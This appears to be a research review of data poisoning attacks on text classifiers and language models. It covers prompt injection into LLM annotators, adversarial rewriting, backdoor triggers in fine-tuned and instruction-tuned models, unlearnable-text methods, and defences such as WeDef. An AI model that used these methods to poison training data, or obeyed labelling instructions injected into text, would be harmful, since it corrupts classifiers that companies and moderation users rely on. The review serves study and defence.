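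Texts with identical features are easy to produce for a bag-of-words classifier. For example, "Good, not bad" and "Bad, not good" have the same word counts but opposite meanings. An attacker could submit many such pairs, and labelling them correctly would not reduce the classifier's uncertainty. Removing duplicates after feature extraction would stop the simplest version of this attack. These points about text are inferred, since Müller and Böttinger tested only images and audio.

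A company can also avoid choosing texts by uncertainty alone. If it picked 250 of the 500 reviews at random, the attacker's share of the labels would fall from 100% to about 51%. In an experiment on artificial data, *Adversarial Learning* (2017) found that pure uncertainty sampling let the attacker lower accuracy over the first 15 label requests. The attack barely affected a selection rule with roughly the opposite preference, but that rule chose too many examples from one class. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) adds that annotators' mistakes on borderline examples help the attacker.

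Active learning can help backdoor attacks too. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted correctly labelled images to make the model less certain about them, so that active learning would select them for labelling. The backdoor worked up to 94% of the time with 0.5–1% of the pool poisoned. The attacker in that study could read the model's parameters, which an outsider who posts reviews can't do.

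### Language models as annotators

Language models are popular annotators because they are cheap and often accurate. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 labelled better than human annotators on four of five types of task, at about a twentieth of the cost. However, *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that language models' labelling errors follow relationships between the classes rather than being random. Small changes to the instructions can also change the labels, according to research summarised in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026).

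An outsider can try to change a label by putting an instruction to the model in their text, a technique called prompt injection. In *Semantics as a Shield*, Li and Shan (2025) analysed results for 200 film reviews, each ending with an instruction to give the wrong label. Accuracy ranged from 49% for GPT-5 to 89% for GPT-4o-mini across nine model configurations. It is unclear how much of the error the instruction caused, because nobody had kept results for the same reviews without it. The individual answers are also missing, so Li and Shan couldn't tell whether a model had obeyed the instruction or failed for another reason.

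Rewording the text can cause a wrong label even when an instruction fails to. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false news until the annotating model misclassified them, for up to eight rounds of feedback. The table gives the share of previously correct labels that became wrong.

| Texts | GPT-4o, injected instruction | GPT-4o, rewritten text | Llama-3-70B, injected instruction | Llama-3-70B, rewritten text |
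|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0% | 52% | 38% | 64% |
| Second spam dataset | 1% | 47% | 67% | 61% |
| Hate speech | 2% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75% | 44% | 86% |
| False news | 6% | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Llama-3-70B judged whether each rewritten text kept its meaning, and Sultana and colleagues found that it had approved some that preserved only fragments of the original. These were evasion tests, so nobody trained a classifier on the wrong labels. But poisoning this way would be cheap, since rewriting a text with GPT-4o cost about seven cents. At a success rate of 52%, an attacker would need about 580 attempts, or $41, to produce 300 wrongly labelled messages, which is a poisoning rate of 3% for a company with 10,000 clean ones. The attacker would have to test the messages on the company's own annotating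 model or hope that they also worked on it.

A dishonest reviewer can do similar damage without changing the text. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied moderation systems in which a language model labels a post, a person comments on the label, and the model decides again. On one hate-speech dataset, false objections lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 from 84% to 63% and that of Gemini-2.5 from 85% to 44%. With most of the models, false objections were more likely to get a harmless post labelled hateful than a hateful post labelled harmless. Instructing the models to treat such objections with caution helped but didn't solve the problem. People who write posts can't normally comment on the labels as a reviewer can, but they might be able to on a platform that lets a language model decide appeals.

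Outside text can also influence training when language models generate examples instead of labelling them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes such an attack on a classifier that screens prompts. A poisoning rate of 1% made the classifier wrongly flag up to 100% of harmless prompts with a chosen feature.

### How annotation errors affect the trained classifier

A classifier can learn a language model's mistakes even without an attacker. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained the same classifier, RoBERTa, on correct labels and on labels from two small language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

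| Task | Correct labels | Labels from the 3-billion model | Labels from the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product category | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political position | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hate speech or offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

With machine-made labels, sentiment accuracy hardly changed, but on harder tasks the classifier lost up to 30 percentage points. Both the annotating model and the trained classifier did worst on rare classes. Adding more machine-labelled texts soon stopped helping because the new labels contained the same systematic errors. Clean texts may therefore not dilute an attacker's wrong labels if the annotating model mislabels them in similar ways.

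Lu and Smith recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model label each text several times, with different examples in the instructions, and replacing inconsistent labels with human ones. This raised accuracy on political positions from 71.5% to 81.6%. The method should also catch an attacker's text that misleads the model only some of the time, but not one that the model mislabels the same way every time.

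### Comparing two sources of labels

Software can also help find poisoned examples if its labels don't depend on those the attacker influenced. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) ignores the given labels and builds a second classifier from the texts and a few words typical of each class, such as *good* for positive reviews, then compares that classifier's labels with the given ones.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 reviews have a flipped label and the second classifier is right 80% of the time. It agrees with the given label whenever it is right about a clean review, but only when it is wrong about a poisoned one, because the poisoned review's label is false.

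| | Clean reviews | Poisoned reviews | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labels agree | 7,600 | 100 | 1.3% |
| The two labels disagree | 1,900 | 400 | 17.4% |

More generally, if a share *e* of the reviews is poisoned and the second classifier has accuracy *a*, the poisoned share where the labels agree is

*e*(1 − *a*) / [*e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*a*].

With two classes, this is less than *e* whenever *a* is above one half, so even a mediocre classifier helps.

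Discarding every review whose labels disagree would remove 1,900 clean ones, many of them hard cases that a classifier could learn a lot from. Jin and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier on the reviews whose labels agree and use it to recover some of the others. They then train another classifier to recognise poisoned texts by comparing the most and least reliable groups.

They tested this against backdoors on two datasets of film reviews and one of news articles. When the trigger was a sentence, the backdoor worked almost every time without a defence, and three earlier defences left its success rate above 83%. WeDef reduced it to between 5% and 20%, and the trained classifier was nearly as accurate as one trained only on clean data. Some errors remain because even a classifier trained on clean data misclassifies some of these texts. The quality of the second classifier matters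 a great deal, since with a cruder version based on two keywords per class, a sentence backdoor still worked 89% of the time on the news articles.

The calculation assumes that the second classifier is no more likely to be wrong on poisoned texts than on clean ones. This is reasonable for a backdoor, whose trigger is unrelated to the class. But in an availability attack, the attacker can choose texts that keyword-based classifiers misclassify, such as sarcastic complaints. If the second classifier were wrong on all 500 poisoned reviews, they would make up 6.2% of the group where the labels agree, more than the original 5%. The same problem arises if the company's original labels came from similar keyword rules, because both sources would make the same mistakes.

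The method also doesn't work against clean-label attacks, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes really were spam, so an accurate second classifier would also label them spam.

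## Are fine-tuned language models harder to poison than word-count classifiers?

Developers commonly build a text classifier by downloading a pretrained language model and fine-tuning it on labelled texts, often scraped from the internet, as *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes. These classifiers tolerate surprisingly many random label errors, but they do much worse when the errors follow a pattern. A small number of examples can also plant a backdoor in them.

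### What fine-tuning changes

A word-count classifier learns only from the victim's data, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from a huge amount of other text, usually by predicting missing words. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has about 110 million parameters in its standard version. Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer and adjusts the parameters to fit the victim's labels.

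As with simpler embeddings, the prior knowledge from pretraining helps protect rare words but also spreads the effect of poisoning to words the attacker never used. The company also needs fewer labels. If it trains on 1,000 reviews instead of 10,000, 30 poisoned reviews make up 3% of the training data instead of 0.3%.

Fine-tuning is not a convex problem, so the result depends on the order of the examples and on when training stops. The certified ceiling of Steinhardt and colleagues and the minimum number of poisoned examples derived by Suya and colleagues assume convex losses, so neither applies to a fine-tuned model. The attacker also cannot compute the exact gradient, because the matrix *H* would have about 12 quadrillion entries for BERT.

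A fine-tuned language model with 110 million parameters can memorise exceptions, so it can learn that one complaint is labelled positive without treating similar complaints as praise. A word-count classifier can do this only if the poisoned review contains something distinctive, such as an invented word that can be given a large weight.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names of people, places and organisations using data with some wrong labels, and found that it learned in three phases. It first learns patterns that explain most of the data. Its performance then stays level for a while before it memorises the wrong labels and gets worse on new text. Scrambling 30% of the labels lowered validation performance by only 0.9% when training stopped in the middle phase.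 The same network without pretraining had no middle phase and was less robust, so most of the resistance comes from pretraining.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in arithmetic. Models trained on a false answer to 3012 + 2473 first learned to give the correct one, 5485, and later memorised the false one.

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, measured how wrong labels affect classification. They flipped labels at random in the IMDB film reviews and in AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes. They also used two sets of news headlines in the African languages Yorùbá and Hausa, which keyword rules had labelled. One rule assigned the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data, with and without early stopping, which means using the version of the model that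 did best on held-out data during training.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Accuracy with correct labels | With early stopping | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20%, random | 94.0% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| IMDB | 40%, random | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| AG-News | 40%, random | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% |
| AG-News | 70%, random | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% |
| Yorùbá | 33%, keyword rules | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
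| Hausa | 50%, keyword rules | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

When 40% of the IMDB labels are flipped at random, the correct label is still more common for every kind of review, so a model that learns only general patterns will mostly learn the right ones. A model that memorises every label does worse. If it gave each new review the label of the most similar training review, it would be right about 60% of the time, close to the 65.1% accuracy measured without early stopping.

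Early stopping doesn't require clean data. The held-out texts in these experiments contained the same kinds of errors as the training set. At moderate levels of random noise, switching to a clean held-out set often changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

With 45% of the IMDB labels flipped at random, BERT was still 80% accurate. But support vector machines also tolerated random flips fairly well in tests by Xiao and colleagues, and deliberately chosen flips did much more damage. A model that tolerates random flips may therefore still fail against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

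The keyword labels are closer to what an attacker might produce, because the errors depend on the words in the text, as they would if someone gave five stars to every complaint about refunds. BERT learned the keyword errors about as readily as the correct labels, and early stopping hardly helped. *NoiseBench* (2024) found the same difference when models were trained to recognise names. They memorised real errors from crowd workers, rules and language models immediately, but simulated errors only later.

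This also makes the wrong labels harder to find. With random flips on AG-News, wrongly labelled articles usually had a higher training loss than correctly labelled ones, so a company could pick most of them out. With the keyword labels, the losses of the two groups overlapped much more. Agro and Aldarmaki (2023), in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, tried removing the examples with the highest losses from the same two African datasets. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.2% on Hausa and fell from 64.7% to 62.2% on Yorùbá. Their best method, which trains two classifiers and learns from the examples on which they agree, reached 49.3% on Hausa and 68.1% on Yorùbá.

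The African datasets exaggerate the danger in some respects. They are small, with only 2,045 and 1,340 training texts. In Hausa, wrong labels outnumbered correct ones for the class "Nigeria", so even a perfect learner would have struggled with that class. An attacker who controls a few percent of the data could make wrong labels outnumber correct ones only for a narrow topic.

### Text that teaches a model the wrong lesson

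Some researchers want to lower a model's accuracy for a benign reason, to stop companies from training on people's posts without permission. They alter the text so that a model learns little from it but leave the labels correct, which makes this a clean-label availability attack.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, replaced one word in each text. An ordinary poisoning attack looks for examples that raise the model's loss on test data. This method instead chooses the replacement that lowers the loss on the altered text itself:

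minimise over θ the average of min *ℓ*(θ; *x* ∘ η, *y*),

where the inner minimum runs over the permitted replacements η, and *x* ∘ η is the text after the replacement. The easiest way to lower the loss is to add a word that gives away the label. In most classes, just five words made up at least 87% of the replacements.

Li and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version, with one symbol for each class, such as an exclamation mark at the end of every positive review and an at sign at the end of every negative one. BERT learns the symbols first. Once it can predict every label from them, the loss and its gradients are almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing else. In one run, the model stopped changing after about 250 steps. The test reviews don't have the symbols, so the model can't use what it learned to classify them.

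Adding a marker to the training texts of a single class can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on unmarked texts from that class alone. When Li and colleagues added the letter "a" to every AG-News training article in the "World" category, a fine-tuned BERT model correctly classified only 1.5% of unmarked "World" articles but 93% of articles in the other categories.

The effect is much weaker when some of the data is unmarked. On film reviews, adding marked text to a small clean set raised accuracy by 0–1%, while adding the same text without marks raised it by 2–6%. The marked reviews barely helped training, but they didn't lower accuracy. An outsider who posts reviews can't mark everyone else's, and a pipeline that removes punctuation would delete many such marks.

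Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, developed a stronger method for large language models. It trains one language model to rewrite questions while leaving the answers unchanged:

1. The rewriting model produces four versions of a batch of questions.
2. A separate copy of a second model trains on each version.
3. Each copy answers clean questions, and the rewriting model receives a higher reward the worse the copy does.
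4. The reward falls if a rewrite changes the meaning too much or reads unnaturally.

This is the two-level problem from earlier, solved by trial and error instead of gradients. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, when all the training questions were rewritten.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After training on clean data | After training on rewritten data |
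|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |

On the science and medical questions, training on the rewritten data made the model perform far worse than it did with no training. Mixing in clean data didn't prevent this. With only 20% of the examples rewritten (a poisoning rate of 25%), accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2% on the science questions and from 63.9% to 31.3% on the medical ones. Earlier methods for unlearnable text, including Li and colleagues' method, lowered average accuracy by less than three percentage points when Zhao and colleagues applied them to the same tasks.

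So correctly labelled text can greatly reduce a modern language model's accuracy. But some of the scores may depend on whether the model's answers are in the expected format as well as whether they are correct. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored 18.6% on the science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. In another test, adding five random words to the end of each question lowered a larger Qwen model's score from 55.6% to 12.3%, a bigger drop than TextCloak caused. The damage also varied between models, and one lost only 1.3 percentage points on reading comprehension. None of the tasks was sentiment analysis or spam filtering, where a classification layer would rule out badly formatted answers.

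### Why a test set misses a backdoor

Most poisoning research on language models studies attacks with the opposite aim, which is to control a few predictions and leave the rest unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists performance on clean data, which the attacker wants to keep the same, among the measures of a successful attack.

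*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* shows that poisoning a fine-tuned model can take very little data. The target was RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, fine-tuned on 67,439 examples from film reviews. The attack added 50 negative sentences that were labelled positive and contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film. It worked every time for all three phrases tested, at a poisoning rate of 0.07%.

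Anyone who searched the data for the phrase would find them, so the paper also developed poisoned examples that don't contain it. To avoid working with *H*, the attacker looks only one training step ahead:

θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(θ; *D* ∪ *P*),

where η is now the size of the step. A change in the features of a poisoned example changes θ′ by −η*M* times that change, where *M* is the same matrix as in the earlier derivation. The gradient of the attacker's objective is therefore −η*M*ᵀ∇*L*(θ′; *V*), where *V* now contains sentences with the phrase and the labels the attacker wants. This is the earlier formula with the number η in place of *H*⁻¹.

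One training step is only a rough approximation of a whole training run, so the attacker averages the gradient over several models and random batches. The attacker then uses the average to score replacements for each word, and swaps one word at a time until no part of the phrase is left. With 50 of these examples, the James Bond attack worked 49% of the time.

In these experiments, validation accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. The usual validation set for this data has 872 sentences, so the drop is about one more misclassified sentence.

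A clean test set misses a backdoor attack because few or none of its texts contain the trigger phrase. If a share *t* of the test texts are negative and contain the phrase, and the attack works on a share *s* of them, accuracy falls by about *ts*. With 5 such reviews among 10,000, even an attack that always works lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. A company could detect the backdoor by putting the phrase into negative reviews, but only if it knew which phrase to try. By contrast, an availability attack that lowered accuracy from 94% to 86% would add about 80 mistakes on a clean test set of 1,000 reviews. Chan, Tay and colleagues make the same distinction in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020). Their backdoor worked on BERT more than 80% of the time with 1% poisoned data.

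High attack success rates are easy to misread as evidence of low accuracy. *A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, attacked sentiment classifiers built on transformers, the type of network that BERT uses. It combined label flipping with the insertion of selected pieces of text, called adversarial artifacts, to achieve the greatest effect with the least poisoned data. Poisoning 0.5% of the original training set, or 50 reviews in a set of 10,000, gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

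*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) defines the attack success rate as the share of altered test texts from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and it reports clean accuracy separately. By that definition, a classifier with a 90% attack success rate can still have normal accuracy on ordinary reviews. The compound study is good evidence that a small amount of poison can control a transformer's predictions, but it doesn't show how much general accuracy the classifier lost.

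### Large language models as classifiers

A company can also use a general language model as a classifier by describing the task in the prompt. Developers prepare models for this through instruction tuning, or training on many tasks written as instructions with answers. Because the same model handles many tasks, poisoned examples for one task can affect others.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) added sentiment examples to the training data that associated the trigger phrase "James Bond" with positive answers. The association carried over to other classification tasks, including detecting obscene comments. Correctly labelled examples could also create it. Stopping training early weakened the attack. The experiments measured errors on texts containing the trigger, not general accuracy.

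The poisoning rate can be a poor guide to the danger of a trigger-based attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The attack did not reduce accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

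The reason is probably the same one that made rare words easy to corrupt in the spam filter. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it provides almost no evidence against the association. But an attacker who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary reviews has to outweigh the clean examples that use the same words, and the number of those examples grows as clean data is added. The constant-number result therefore probably doesn't extend to availability attacks.

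Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number sequences in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered ordinary questions in German. Another copy trained on those sequences plus 100,000 similar ones, which the model had written without that instruction in reply to prompts with other names or no name. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

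They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the task isn't responsible. The predicted strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean ones. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03.

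The closest experiment to text classification used handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner and labelled them all as 7. The classifier also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With the patch added to test images of those four digits, it classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier misclassified at most 0.3% of test images as 7. This result also concerns a trigger rather than general accuracy.

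Suppose every poisoned review complains about a refund, mentions a certain name and has a positive label. If there are few honest complaints about refunds, the classifier may learn that *refund* is positive and misclassify ordinary complaints. Adding honest complaints would correct that, but would leave the name as the only explanation for the false labels. The same clean data could thus weaken an availability attack and strengthen a backdoor triggered by the name.

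Clean data doesn't always have this effect. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples, and it weakened again when training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Clarke and colleagues also cite an attack on the human preference data used to train chatbots, which failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

### Why there are so few attacks on accuracy

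Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have tried to lower the general accuracy of a fine-tuned text classifier. TextCloak comes closest, but its tasks were different. Shafee and colleagues lowered a tweet classifier's general performance, but they attacked a specialised neural network. *PoisonForge* (2026) is more typical, as it planted targeted behaviour in 12 language models. With 10 poisoned examples (1% of the training set), the attack worked 38.8% of the time on average, and scores on standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original.

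Fine-tuned models may be hard to damage in this way, and researchers may not publish attacks that fail. The results on random label flips fit this explanation. But the models aren't immune, since the keyword labels and TextCloak both caused large losses.

Researchers also have reasons to study backdoors rather than attacks on accuracy. A backdoor is a more worrying threat because it needs few poisoned examples and an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect it. Optimising an attack on accuracy also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to fine-tune a model repeatedly to see what his examples do. TextCloak trains a new copy of the model for every candidate batch, whereas the KKT attack on a linear spam filter took only seconds.

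The gap probably has more to do with researchers' preferences and the resources these attacks require than with fine-tuned models' resistance to poisoning, because few of these studies attempted an optimised attack on accuracy. None of the studies of fine-tuned models described here tried an attack like those of Koh and colleagues on the IMDB reviews.

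## Why do results differ between datasets, and how should attacks be tested?

At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attacks designed to get past outlier removal raised a linear classifier's error by about 21 percentage points on the Enron emails and 17 on the IMDB film reviews. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the best known attacks raise error by less than four points, even when the victim removes no outliers. In their 2023 comparison, Suya and colleagues looked for properties of the data that could explain such differences.

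### Three measurements of a dataset

A linear classifier reduces every example to a score, *w*·*x*, where *w* holds the weights and *x* the features. Suya and colleagues train a classifier on clean data and make three measurements of its scores:

- **Separability** is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes, √(*p*₊Var₊ + *p*₋Var₋), where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the classes' shares of the data and Var₊ and Var₋ are the variances of their scores.
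- **Reach**, which they call the projected constraint size, is the highest score minus the lowest score that any example in the feasible set can have.

Doubling every weight in a classifier doubles separability, spread and reach without changing its predictions, so the comparison between datasets uses two ratios, separability to spread and separability to reach. Suppose a one-feature classifier has class averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and cleaning accepts values from −10 to 10. The separability is 2 (the distance between the averages), the spread is 1, and the reach is 20 (the width of the accepted range). The ratios are therefore 2/1 = 2 and 2/20 = 0.1. If cleaning accepts only values from −3 to 3, the second ratio rises to 2/6, or about 0.33.

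Suya and colleagues prove what the best possible attack is for a classifier with one feature. They assume two equally common classes whose feature values follow bell curves of the same width, the hinge loss, and a weight that can only be +1 or −1. The best attack places mislabelled examples at the two ends of the permitted range, −*u* and *u*. This either shifts the decision boundary or makes training choose the opposite weight, which reverses the predictions.

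A reversal depends on how far out the attacker can go. With the correct weight and the boundary at zero, each poisoned example has a hinge loss of 1 + *u*. With the reversed weight it has none, but the clean examples fit worse. If the class averages are ±1 and the standard deviation is 1, the average clean loss is 0.40 with the correct weight and 2.01 with the reversed one. Training therefore reverses the classifier once ε(1 + *u*) exceeds 1.61, which at a poisoning rate of 3% requires a *u* of about 53. The same calculation gives these results for other classes:

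| Class averages | Standard deviation | Error without an attack | Permitted range needed for a reversal at 3% | Error after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 15.9% | ±53 | 84.1% |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | ±59 | 97.7% |
| ±3 | 1 | 0.1% | ±132 | 99.9% |

If the range is too narrow for a reversal, even the best attack adds less than 0.2 percentage points in these three cases. Real classifiers can shrink or redistribute their weights instead of reversing them all, so the damage probably grows more gradually.

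With many features, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit. For the hinge loss, the error after the best attack can't exceed

(average loss of the clean model on clean data) + ε(1 + reach).

This limit uses the clean model and is a looser version of the one Steinhardt and colleagues calculated. Well-separated classes with little spread keep the first term small, and a short reach keeps the second small. The limit can show that a dataset is safe, but not that it is vulnerable. When Suya and colleagues searched for the model that gives the lowest limit, they got 20.1% for the digits 1 and 7 at 3% poisoning, while the best attack reached an error of only 3.6%. A much stronger attack therefore remains possible in theory.

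### Why emails and film reviews are easier to damage

The table shows the most damaging attack on a linear SVM at 3% poisoning. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Adult contains census records. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the classifier's boundary.

| Dataset | Error without an attack | Increase (percentage points) | Separability / spread | Separability / reach |
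|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On MNIST 1–7, the gap between the class averages covers 23% of the range that poisoned examples can occupy. On Enron it covers only 1%, partly because a text dataset has a large vocabulary. Suppose a filter has 5,000 words, half with a weight of +0.1 and half with −0.1, and accepts up to five uses of each. An unpoisoned email with 60 positive and 40 negative words scores 2, and one with the opposite mix scores −2. An attacker can score 1,250 by using every positive word five times, or −1,250 by doing the same with the negative words. The gap of 4 between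 the unpoisoned emails is therefore 0.16% of the attacker's range of 2,500.

A dataset's error rate without an attack poorly predicts how easy it is to poison. Filtering the Enron dataset almost eliminated this error but left the dataset just as easy to poison, while the Adult dataset has the highest error without an attack and is among the hardest to poison.

The IMDB figure is less comparable than the rest. The attacks took too long to run on that dataset, so Suya and colleagues used the increase reported by Koh and colleagues, whose attacks had to pass data sanitisation. The damage might be greater without sanitisation.

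Adult fits the pattern only because the ratios in the table exclude test examples that the clean model misclassified. With all test examples included, Adult's ratio of separability to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. Suya and colleagues argue that the correctly classified examples are the relevant ones for predicting new errors. They also say that their results show correlation, not causation. Eight datasets are a small sample, especially as three are pairs of MNIST digits and two are versions of Enron.

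Their sanitisation experiments give some further support. Applying the distance and slab rules to Enron raised the ratio of separability to reach from 0.01 to 0.11 and cut the error added by the attack from 31.9 to 25.6 points. With the same rules, Dogfish had a similar ratio, 0.12, but the attack added only 4.3 points. Reach alone therefore doesn't determine the damage. The rules didn't change the heavy overlap between Enron's classes.

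Better features can reduce the damage from poisoning by separating the classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features that several image networks had extracted from photographs of trucks and ships. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the increase in error. A company that replaces word counts with good embeddings might get the same benefit, but this experiment used only images.

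### Why an average can mislead

An average over a test set can hide large differences between individual examples. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure robustness separately for each test example. Their measure is the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to flip for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the test example the attacker's chosen class.

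They prove that finding the exact number is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Instead they calculate two limits:

1. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the answers.
2. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test example with the desired label, train a classifier, and count the original training examples it gets wrong. Flipping those labels would make the classifier fit.

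They then flipped the labels found in the second step, retrained the model, and checked whether it assigned the desired class to the test example. The table gives averages for four text datasets, first with bag-of-words features and then with BERT features.

| Dataset | Training texts | Labels to flip, at most (word counts / BERT) | Success after retraining (word counts / BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
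| Film-review sentences | 6,920 | 25% / 16% | 99% / 97% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 11% / 9% | 61% / 54% |
| Student essays | 11,678 | 4% / 3% | 21% / 22% |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 24% / 21% | 100% / 99% |

The essays look easiest to attack when measured by the number of flips and hardest when measured by the success rate. Training may not choose a suitable classifier even if one exists. The upper limit also includes mistakes that the classifier would make without an attack, so part of the 24% for tweets probably reflects how hard tweets are to classify. The lower limits, which average fewer than eight labels, are of little help for most of these texts. They are probably this low because a linear classifier with hundreds of features can fit almost any labels in a small group.

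In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar variation with images. They attacked 100 photographs of planes, trying to make the classifier assign each one to each of nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight trials and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

Images that a clean model classified correctly throughout training were usually harder to attack. Among plane images, the attack success rate was 47% for the 50 most consistently classified and 94% for the 50 least consistently classified. The model's final confidence could not replace consistency as a predictor of attack success, and consistency did not predict success on a second dataset with only 500 training images per class.

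Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results for the hardest targets, because success on easy ones is weak evidence of an attack's strength. A company assessing its risk should also look at the easiest targets, since an attacker who can choose will prefer those. Tests of an availability attack on reviews would therefore report errors separately for short reviews, mixed reviews and particular topics.

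### How to measure the damage

Test error can hide most of the damage when one class is rare. Suppose a company tests a comment filter on 950 harmless comments and 50 abusive ones:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments caught | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 10 of 950 | 5 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| F1 for the abusive class | 0.80 | 0.31 |
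| Average F1 of the two classes | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The filter now misses four fifths of the abuse, yet its accuracy has fallen by only 2.5 points. A filter that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. The error rate for each class shows the problem most directly, though F1 shows it too. The choice of metric matters less when the classes are balanced. For example, when Khan and Abusager flipped 20% of the labels on handwritten digits, logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy and 7.2 of average F1.

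The starting error also affects how serious an increase looks. At 3% poisoning, the error on MNIST 6–9 rises from 0.3% to 3.0%, which is ten times as many mistakes, while on Adult it rises from 21.5% to 24.7%. Suya and colleagues count both datasets as robust because they measure the increase in percentage points, but they acknowledge that the relative increase may matter more in security applications.

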